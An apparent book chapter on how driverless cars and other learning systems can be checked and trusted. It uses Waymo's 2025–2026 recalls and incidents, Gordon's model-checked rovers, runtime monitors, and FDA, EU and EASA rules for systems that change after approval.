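*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation and lists the mass freeze among the mistakes human drivers would typically avoid. Three days after the power cut, Waymo explained that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the cut. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that they could go, and Waymo said there were so many requests at once that the answers came late.

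### What a car does when it is unsure

Many times a second, a driverless car's software detects the objects around the car, predicts what each will do next, and chooses a path and a speed. If the software finds no path that it rates as safe enough, the car slows down or stops, and it may send a question to a remote worker.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes this remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The remote worker answers the question, and the car goes on driving itself. If something fails, the car has to come to a safe stop without help from anyone on board. It has to do this only within its *operational design domain*, the places, weather and other conditions the company designed it for.

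Remote assistance works well when cars need help at different times. Suppose 500 cars each send one request an hour, and 50 remote workers need half a minute to answer each one. The workers receive about eight requests a minute and could answer 100. If a power cut causes all 500 cars to request help at the same moment, the last car waits five minutes. A car stopped at a dark junction for five minutes also holds up traffic, which can cause other cars to request help.

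Asking was a sensible precaution for a single car, but it worked poorly when a whole fleet did it. Waymo said it would update all its cars with information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The change can't be properly tested until there is another large power cut.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop until it has finished. Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed and then drove on too early.

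| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car in Atlanta drives around a bus while children are getting off |
| 17 October | The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction in all affected cars |
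| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of the Atlanta case from the media. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop sign. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought similar cases had very likely happened before.

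Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no known trouble around school buses before the August release. With the new prediction method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

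Waymo's designers had planned for stopped school buses, so by our definition one is not an unexpected event. They had not foreseen that a change to the prediction method would make one of their provisions conflict with another. A car that followed only the rule about stopping for school buses would have stayed where it was.

The engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out the correction immediately instead of waiting for the next regular release. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Because Waymo owns all the cars and updates them remotely, the recall took no cars off the road, and the company filed it three weeks after the last car had received the correction.

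Waymo tests each update in simulation before releasing it. Engineers can replay situations recorded by real cars, vary the details, and see how the new software responds. They can also invent situations. In February 2026 Waymo described a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates events its cars have almost never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This gives the software some of the varied practice that seems to help human experts adapt. But someone has to think of each scene and know what the car should do in it. Catching the August fault required only a simulation of an ordinary bus and a check that the car stayed where it was until the sign folded back.

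### A wrong answer from Michigan

In the Austin case of 12 January, a car passed a school bus for a different reason, a remote worker's wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which relies on video, a Waymo with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on a wide, undivided street at about 7:55 in the morning. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop signs were still out.

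The car had detected enough to stop, and the flashing lights were still in front of it, but like Turing's obedient child machine, it acted on what a person told it, in this case a one-word answer. By our criteria, its grounds for waiting were reasonable, and better than its grounds for following the answer.

Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. Comparing Waymo with human drivers matters for judging the risk, but a school district can fairly expect more from a company that can correct its whole fleet in under two weeks.

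NHTSA had already asked about remote workers in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. It asked what part they played when a car encountered a school bus, and what criteria they or the car used to decide that the car could go. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when pupils were arriving and leaving, until the company could be sure the cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January, that the passes had continued after the recall, and that the district was repeating its request.

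### Did the correction fail?

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 cars. NHTSA said most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

Whether that shows the correction did nothing depends on how long each period lasted. The faulty release was in most cars for about nine weeks before the correction was complete. About 34 weeks of school passed between then and the opening of the query. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so suppose there were 20, with 9 before the correction was complete and 11 after.

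| Assumption about the 11 later incidents | School weeks | Incidents per week |
|---|---|---|
| (The 9 earlier incidents, for comparison) | 9 | 1.0 |
| They were spread over the whole period | 34 | 0.3 |
| They all happened before March 2026 | 12 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the correction would have removed about two thirds of the problem. In the second, it would have achieved almost nothing, and the improvement would be due to something Waymo did later. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If that is right, the second case may be closer to the truth. But a citation requires someone to see the car and report it, and the size of the fleet also changed.

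We think the evidence shows that the correction was incomplete, not that it was useless, because it dealt with one cause and the January case had another. Waymo's own claim at the time was fairly modest. Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, reports that the company believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". NHTSA now has to find out what caused the later incidents, and it may ask for another recall.

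### Closed ramps and rows of cones

Roadworks caused problems again, and more clearly this time. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), first describes incidents in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures and their response to them.

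On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A human driver may also swerve between cones to avoid a crash, but will normally know that the lane is closed and get out of it.

Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one rider had expected to die and that the company offered three free rides. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had already entered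 a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every car had the new software four days later.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were using their vehicles to hold back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections. Waymo pointed out that nobody had crashed or been hurt near the Highway 101 works.

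The ban covers driverless testing as well as paid trips, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo has corrected the problems. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the other states too. It had offered freeway service in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

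Roadworks are a good test of transfer because no two look quite the same. The clue was a sign at a ramp in Phoenix, a row of cones in the Bay Area, and the way police vehicles were moving on Interstate 280. Most people see all of these as ways of closing a road. Waymo's repeated trouble suggests that its software handled them more like separate problems, although the company has not published enough about the November cases to settle this.

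### Fireworks and floods

Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic on 4 July 2026 as crowds left San Francisco's waterfront after a fireworks show. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* collects the press reports. Some cars ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks. One drove over a lit firework with passengers on board, and Waymo said another caught fire after driving over fireworks. Nobody was hurt.

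The jam was predictable, since the date of the show is known in advance. Each car was probably behaving reasonably by waiting its turn, but a human taxi driver with a low battery would have left early or refused the trip, and a dispatcher would have stopped sending cars. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations. The Machine Record's entry mentions no later change to the cars or their dispatching, so we may not know whether anyone learned from this jam until the next big fireworks show.

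Waymo responded more quickly to floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, without passengers, came to deep water on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 cars, and in early May it was still working on a permanent remedy. The interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars would meet less water, but it did not make them better at dealing with it.

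Waymo followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Two of the remaining cars still got into difficulty on flooded San Francisco streets, and the company suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that one of them stopped in front of water spouting out of manhole covers and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use.

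Unlike the car in April, which drove on when it should have stopped, this one stopped. That was much safer for anyone inside, but the car's position made the jam worse. Turing had foreseen, in his example of a faulty traffic light, that stopping could cause further difficulty. To do better, the car would have needed to consider the drivers behind it as well as the water in front, and perhaps back into a side street.

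Another storm and unusually high tides were on the way. St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, reports that Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before they arrived. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, notes that the pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no fixed end.

### Who learned?

A Waymo that passed a school bus in the morning was just as likely to pass one in the afternoon, because driving past the bus changed nothing in its software. The car supplied a recording, and people at the company noticed the pattern, traced it to the August release and wrote the correction. Engineers did the learning for the car, as they do for other retrained systems.

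The fleet did learn in the broad sense, since what some cars had done permanently changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars within twelve days.

The engineers came closest to learning in the educational sense. In the bus case, they worked out why the cars drove on, could give evidence for their explanation, and changed the rule that had caused the trouble. They were weaker at transferring what they learned, because a correction for one set of roadworks did not prevent trouble at the next.

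The people running the service did most of the learning during the storms. They first reduced the fleet, then suspended the service during the flood, and then suspended it before the next one. Dusparic and Cardozo wanted a machine to recognise when its goal was out of reach and give it up in time. Here people did that, and the cars had no part in the decision.

Three of Waymo's filings involve cases where the software had much of the information it needed but gave the wrong thing priority, a fault that better cameras would not have fixed. In the school bus cases, the car had usually detected the bus, since it had slowed or stopped for it. In the flood case, the car had detected the water. In at least some of the construction cases, the software put avoiding other hazards first. Engineers set the priorities, one correction at a time, and so supplied the judgement of what mattered, which Wertheimer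 counted as part of understanding.

### The crash record

All this has to be weighed against the cars' routine driving, where the evidence strongly favours Waymo. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures from late 2025. Compared with human drivers, its cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer gives the last figure as "12 times fewer", which is about the same, since 92% fewer means 8 such crashes for every 100 by human drivers.

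To get such figures, Waymo's researchers count crashes per million driverless miles, regardless of fault. They compare this rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, calculated from police reports and traffic estimates. They adjust the benchmark for the streets where the cars actually drive and for crashes that people never report. For example, if the police record 2 injury crashes per million miles and a third of all such crashes go unreported, the true rate is 3. Driverless cars with a rate of 0.6 would be 80% below the adjusted benchmark and 70% below the unadjusted one, so a mistake in the adjustment for unreported crashes could not account for most of the difference.

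A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims rather than police reports. It estimated that human drivers would have led to about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 9 property damage claims and 2 injury claims. Because two injury claims are so few, chance has a large effect on the result, and the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The journalist Timothy Lee went through 38 of Waymo's more serious crashes in 2025 and found that other road users had caused most of them.

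Critics are cautious about this research, partly because Waymo's own employees produced much of it. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars without automatic brakes, so a driverless car can beat that average without beating a careful driver in a new car. Waymo also chooses where and when to drive, and takes its cars off the road in some of the worst weather. Its cars have also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. Average American drivers would have been involved in only one or two fatal crashes over the 100 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by July 2025.

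A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it can be to compare a driverless taxi with a careful human driver. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school there. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so it would have been more than five times as great at 14 as at 6. But it was drop-off time, with a crossing guard and other children nearby, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with.

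The crash figures include the surprises if somebody got hurt. If cars in construction zones had injured many people, the 80% would be lower, so it would be wrong to subtract the incidents in this section from the crash record as though nobody had counted them. The figures leave out everything short of a crash, such as a child waiting while a taxi went past, or an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car. Maxwell's summary mentions that city leaders in Austin alleged that Waymos obstructed the response to a mass shooting. Waymo told CNN that such incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

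An average also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 human drivers has one chance in a thousand of driving into a closed lane on a given day. On most days, two or fewer will do it. If 1,000 cars run the same software and it mishandles one kind of closure that appears once every thousand days, all of them may drive in on that day and none on the others. The average is the same, but emergency services can cope much more easily with scattered failures than with simultaneous ones. Seven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes on one day in May, and the power cut stopped cars all over San Francisco.

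For these reasons we think the crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers on ordinary days, but much weaker evidence of how safe they would be on a day unlike any before it. The record also describes past software better than current software. The cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and the software release that caused them to drive past school buses came out the following month.

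## How can a system that changes itself be checked?

Evidence about a machine, such as Waymo's crash record, is evidence about the version that produced it. A company like Waymo can manage this because it decides when to release a new version and can test it first. A system that learns during use can become a new version at any moment without anyone deciding that it should.

A regulator normally examines and approves a fixed design, and the manufacturer then has to keep to it. If a machine adapts after approval, it may no longer be the one the regulator examined. The simplest remedy is to prevent the machine from changing, but this also stops it learning. Engineers who want it to keep learning can check it again after each change, or surround the changing part with something fixed.

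### What testing can establish

Verification means showing, by proof or systematic testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. Testing alone can rarely cover every situation. If a robot's behaviour depends on 40 true-or-false conditions, such as whether a certain door is open, there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying each one once, at a thousand tests a second, would take about 35 years, and the order in which the conditions arise may matter too.

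Testers can check a system on a random sample of tests. If it passes all n of them, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. The claim holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and only for the system as it was when tested. If the system has learned something since, it is slightly different from the one tested. Most of the earlier runs are probably still informative, but someone has to work out what the change could affect to know which ones.

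### Gordon's rovers

A computer can check a system that changes itself if the system is simple enough. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, describes agents that recheck their plans each time they learn something. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. That law is too general for a computer to check, so Gordon replaces it with specific requirements such as "Never delete a user's file."

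Her main example is an imaginary mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to a middle rover, which takes them to a lander. Each machine's plan is a *finite-state machine*, a short list of states with rules for moving between them. This is the lander's:

| Lander's state | What it may do | Next state if the middle rover is receiving | Next state if the middle rover is delivering |
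|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Transmit to Earth, or pause | Receiving after a transmission, Pausing after a pause | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Receive samples | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | Pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

The mission has two requirements. The middle rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and whenever the far rover has delivered, the lander must eventually carry out its receiving action. Each rover has two states and the lander has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combined states. A program called a model checker searches every combined state the machines can reach and every sequence of actions they could take. It found that the original plans meet both requirements.

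Even here, few people could tell that by looking at the plans. The number of possible combinations of states also grows very fast as machines are added. Twenty machines with three states each have about 3.5 billion combined states.

When conditions change, an agent adjusts its plan one small step at a time and runs the check again before relying on the new plan. If the check fails, the checker gives a sequence of actions that breaks the requirement. The agent can then go back to the old plan and try another change, or repair the new one.

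If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, the plan does not need to be rechecked, whatever the requirements are. A plan meets a requirement if every sequence of actions it permits does so, and a deletion can only remove sequences. By the same reasoning, a plan that permits no actions meets every requirement, so Gordon adds that the learner must make sure it has not produced a useless plan.

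Another of her changes looks just as harmless. When the lander has transmitted while the middle rover was receiving, it now stays in Transmitting instead of moving to Receiving. The lander gains no new action or state. But the middle rover may have started delivering in the same step, and it can then deliver while the lander transmits, which the first requirement forbids. Examining the lander's plan alone would not reveal this fault.

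### Why some changes need only a partial recheck

For example, a hospital delivery robot's plan cycles through Charging, Loading, Travelling and Unloading. The plan also contains a state left over from the factory, Test, in which the robot drives with its doors open. No move leads to Test, so the robot meets the requirement that it never drive with its doors open. It also meets the requirement that it eventually unload every parcel.

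| What the robot learns | Recheck for "never drive with the doors open" | Recheck for "eventually unload every parcel" |
|---|---|---|
| To stop loading at night | None | None |
| To go to Charging instead of Unloading when its battery is low | None | From Travelling onwards |
| To reverse while travelling | Only the new action | From Travelling onwards |
| To go from Charging to Test | From Test onwards | From Charging onwards |

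A "never" requirement can fail only if the change makes a new action or state reachable. The low-battery rule sends the robot to a state it could already reach, and the checker has already searched everything that follows from there, so the rule cannot break a "never" requirement. It can break the "eventually" requirement, because a robot with a worn-out battery might alternate between Travelling and Charging forever with the same parcel on board. The last change lets the robot reach a part of the plan it could not reach before, and a search of that part finds the open doors at once.

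The speedup matters little with five states, but in large plans it can determine whether a machine has time to check itself at all. In Gordon's experiments, one of the partial methods was up to half a billion times faster than a full check. If the old plan was correct, her partial methods do not pass a change that violates a requirement of these two kinds. Some of them raise false alarms, so an agent that uses those will occasionally reject a safe improvement. When several machines learn separately, deletions are the only changes in her list that remain safe without a recheck, as the lander's case suggests.

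The method suits an agent whose plan fits in a table and whose surroundings change gradually. A neural network with billions of internal numbers has no such table, but engineers can still prove some things about it by calculating with ranges of inputs instead of single inputs. If a program multiplies floor area by 3, every house with an area between 1 and 2 gets a price between 3 and 6, including houses that nobody tested. In a large network, the calculated ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. Even x − x, which is always 0, gets a range from −1 to 1 when x is between 0 and 1 and the calculation handles the two terms separately.

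Better methods exist, and researchers hold a regular competition for them. But *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports that scale is still a problem and that the tools can express only a limited variety of requirements. Learning makes checking harder because a training step can alter the network's output for almost any input, so a recheck often can't be confined to a small part of the system.

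### A fixed guard around a changing system

If nobody can verify the part that learns, it may be enough to verify something simpler that can override it. A *monitor* compares the system's behaviour with a limit while the system runs. When the system is about to cross the limit, a simpler controller that engineers already trust takes over.

Suppose a learning program drives a cart through a warehouse at 2 metres per second. The monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, during which the cart covers 1 metre. Braking at 1 metre per second squared then stops it in 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. The trusted controller must therefore brake as soon as an obstacle is 3 metres away. The engineers have to verify only the distance sensor, the switch and the brakes. The program can keep learning about routes and corners without anyone having to examine how each new version differs from the last.

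Farrell and colleagues describe several such designs:

- A robot that inspects a nuclear site has a safety system that runs alongside its controller. The two must be physically separate and independent.
- In a simulated warehouse, a monitor checks the distance between a robot hanging from the ceiling and a human worker.
- A robotic arm for catching space debris has 20 written requirements. When researchers deliberately introduced faults, the monitors could detect them. The tests also showed that requirements which seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.
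- A *shield* prevents a reinforcement learning agent from taking forbidden actions, both in training and in use.

The guard also depends on assumptions. If the warehouse floor is wet and the brakes provide only half the usual braking force, the cart needs 5 metres to stop. The monitor still triggers the brakes only when the obstacle is 3 metres away, so the cart hits it at about 1.4 metres per second. This is a distribution shift, and the monitor can't adapt to it because it is fixed. An engineer could set the limit at 5 metres to be safe, but the cart would then brake for obstacles it could easily have avoided. Farrell and colleagues warn that a badly designed restriction can leave a system that is safe only because it is no longer usefully autonomous.

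Someone or something also has to switch from the adaptive controller to the trusted one in time. The pilot of the X-15-3 could have turned the adaptive controller off, but he was in a spin. The trusted controller also needs a safe action to take, and an aircraft in flight can't stop as a cart usually can.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Rechecking and monitoring both compare the machine with a list of requirements, so they can miss faults the list doesn't cover. Gordon's mission requires the lander to carry out its receiving action "eventually". A lander that takes ten years to do so, or that drops the sample, still meets this requirement. A collision monitor would have reported no fault when a Waymo drove past a school bus without hitting anyone.

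Better requirements are hard to write because much of what people expect of one another has never been made exact. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, give the example of the British Highway Code's rule that drivers who have overtaken should return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. An engineer might translate this as moving back once the car behind is two seconds away, which is 50 metres at 25 metres per second. In dense traffic such a gap may never appear, and the car will then stay in the overtaking lane and miss its exit. Instructors teach human learners these special cases, and the driving test checks that learners interpret the rules in much the same way.

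Under another rule in the Code, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. To apply it, a car has to assume something about what the other driver will do. If the assumption is wrong, any proof that relied on it no longer applies.

This problem remains even though computers can now prove very difficult things. Volunteers could quickly check the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because experts had already agreed on an exact statement of the hypothesis, whereas there is no agreed, exact definition of considerate driving.

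Abeywickrama and colleagues ask for specifications that cover more than function and safety. Their paper came out of a British research workshop in 2021 and consists mostly of open questions. For a drone that has learned to land in gusty wind, they ask how to specify what it should do in situations beyond its training. For a swarm of robots, the specification has to cover the behaviour of the whole swarm, which nobody programmed directly. For emergency work, they want designers to specify how a system should adapt to the people and circumstances it finds, and to include social, legal and ethical rules from the start. They also say that a system's trustworthiness depends partly on confidence that it can adapt its functions as required.

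A useful specification for a machine whose functions evolve would have to cover what may change as well as what the machine must do. The hospital robot's specification might allow it to learn new routes and loading times, forbid it to learn new uses for its doors, and require a person's consent before it takes on a new kind of cargo. The engineers would not need to foresee each route, but they would still need to foresee that new uses for the doors could cause problems.

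### What engineers still count as unsolved

Farrell and colleagues published their report in June 2026, based on a workshop of 30 specialists two years earlier. They still list several problems with systems that learn:

- Engineers cannot yet describe open, changing surroundings in a way that is both realistic and simple enough for proofs.
- Learned components have no explicit meaning to check against, and they are very sensitive to the data they meet. Results about a single neural network do not yet add up to a guarantee about the whole system.
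- Some requirements are hard even to define. "Avoid collisions with pedestrians" is difficult enough, and "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" is harder.
- Nobody knows how many tests are enough, or how to combine proofs, simulations and physical trials into one measure of confidence.
- A change in the surroundings, the law or the system itself can invalidate earlier checks.

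One of their examples shows how a fault can arise between components. A car's camera system correctly recognises a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus, but the car concludes that a pedestrian is crossing the road. The seriousness of an error also depends on its consequences, which a simple error rate doesn't measure. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign delays the car by a few seconds, while mistaking it for a 30 mph sign could kill someone.

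The list records specialists' opinions, and it has a bias. Machine learning was not central to eight of the eleven projects they discussed, so they may have known more about the difficulties of verifying learned systems than about the latest attempts to overcome them. Still, their observation that the clearest successes come from closed factories and warehouses fits what happened to Waymo at roadworks. They even suggest that, for now, learned components may belong mainly in the parts of a system that safety does not depend on.

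### American rules for medical devices

Regulators cannot wait for these problems to be solved, because manufacturers already want to sell products that change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed approach. A manufacturer normally has to apply again to make a significant change to a medical device. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application and then make the planned changes without applying each time.

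FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the final version of August 2025 keeps them. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The 2024 text explicitly includes changes that software makes automatically ("continuous learning").

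Suppose a program marks suspicious spots on photographs of skin, and its plan allows retraining for new cameras. Each new version must find at least 90% of the cancers in a set of test images and clear at least 80% of the harmless spots. The manufacturer can release a version that scores 93% and 85% without a new application, but not if the second score falls to 78%. The manufacturer will probably also have to apply again if it wants the program to examine children and the plan covers only adults.

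The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the plan must state whether changes are automatic or manual, how often they may happen, and whether they are global or local. With local changes, a hundred hospitals could have a hundred different versions of the program, and a fault in one version might never appear in the others.

If a manufacturer departs from its change plan, FDA says the device will generally be legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can have it seized. The agency also limits gradual drift. Many manufacturers get approval by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan.

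The test images must be independent of the training images and never used in training. Frequent updates weaken this safeguard. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A device that updates itself every night would therefore need fresh test data or a much stricter threshold for passing.

The most permissive option went unused for a long time. Healthcare Dive reports that, around the time of the 2024 guidance, Jessica Paulsen of the FDA said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. The manufacturers with change plans had left the decision to update to people.

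### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

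Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A program that ranks job applicants and then learns from who got the job is partly learning from its own rankings. If it wrongly ranked graduates of one college last, few of them would be hired, and the hiring results would seem to confirm the ranking.

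The exception is broader than the American one in that no outside body has to agree to the planned changes to many kinds of high-risk system, because the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems.

Article 43 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval rules. For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules that take account of the Act's technical requirements, as its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* explains. EASA classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

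EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 covers models that finish learning before approval and do not change afterward. Its first formal proposal, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning at those levels, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, that the agency still had to respond to them, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

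In June the agency also released a draft of wider guidance, which it says adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 (EASA, 2026). Covering reinforcement learning does not mean allowing systems to learn in flight, since a system can finish that learning in a simulator and then stay frozen like any other. Until there are special rules, a retrained model is a change to an approved design. A company with the right authorisation can approve minor design changes itself, but major ones generally go to the agency.

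| Rules | What may change without a new approval | May the system make the change by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Significant changes in an authorised plan, if they pass the planned tests, and changes too minor to need an application | Yes, if the plan provides for it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment, and other changes that are not substantial | Yes, within those limits |
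| EASA, aircraft | No special allowance for learning, though authorised companies can approve minor design changes themselves | Not under the guidance for frozen models |

The American and European plans resemble Gordon's method in that the authorities or designers accept a procedure for making changes rather than one fixed result. But the checks in the American and European plans are much weaker, because a manufacturer's test set only samples what a large model does, whereas Gordon's model checker searches everything a small plan permits.

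All these rules allow at most the changes that somebody planned, but a plan can cover a range of responses to events that nobody foresaw. Cully's damaged robot, for example, found its new gait in a map made in advance. A regulator could in principle approve the map, the search method and a top speed, and whichever gait the robot chose would need no further approval. If none of the gaits worked, the robot would have to stop and wait for someone to authorise a new one.

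## Does trust in new situations require learning in the educational sense?

A person who passes a driving test may drive for fifty years without needing approval for how she handles a flooded road or failed traffic lights. Regulators give no machine that much freedom. This may be prejudice, or we may presume something about people that we cannot presume about machines. If that something is learning in the educational sense, a machine without it may not deserve our trust outside the conditions in which it was tested.

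### Relying on a thing and trusting an agent

Many philosophers conclude that trust is more than reliance. We rely on a shelf to hold our books, and we may be annoyed if it collapses, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. According to *Black Box Deployed* (2025), a paper on criteria for artificial moral agents, someone who trusts accepts being vulnerable because they expect the other party to act well, or at least to do no harm. Reliability is necessary for this but not enough. People can also rely on something they don't trust, as many do when they use a free app despite suspecting that the company sells their data.

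Engineers often use "trustworthy" in a less demanding sense. *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Brian Randell, who calls a computer system trustworthy if "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". That definition could also apply to an object as simple as a good shelf.

Management researchers divide trust into competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). People judge competence one field at a time, so they don't expect a good plumber to be a good accountant. They judge integrity more broadly, so a plumber who lies about the bill loses their trust in other matters too, and may lose them as customers even if they would have forgiven a leaking pipe.

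A driverless taxi has some competence, but it is less clear that it has motives or honesty. One solution is to look for integrity in the people who make and run it. A passenger can rely on the car to brake and trust the company to report the car's failures. This works fairly well for honesty but not for motives, because even honest makers can build a system that skilfully pursues an aim they never intended, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.

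We begin with reliance because someone crossing the road in front of a driverless car needs it to stop, whether or not it deserves trust in the fuller sense.

### The argument from the driving licence

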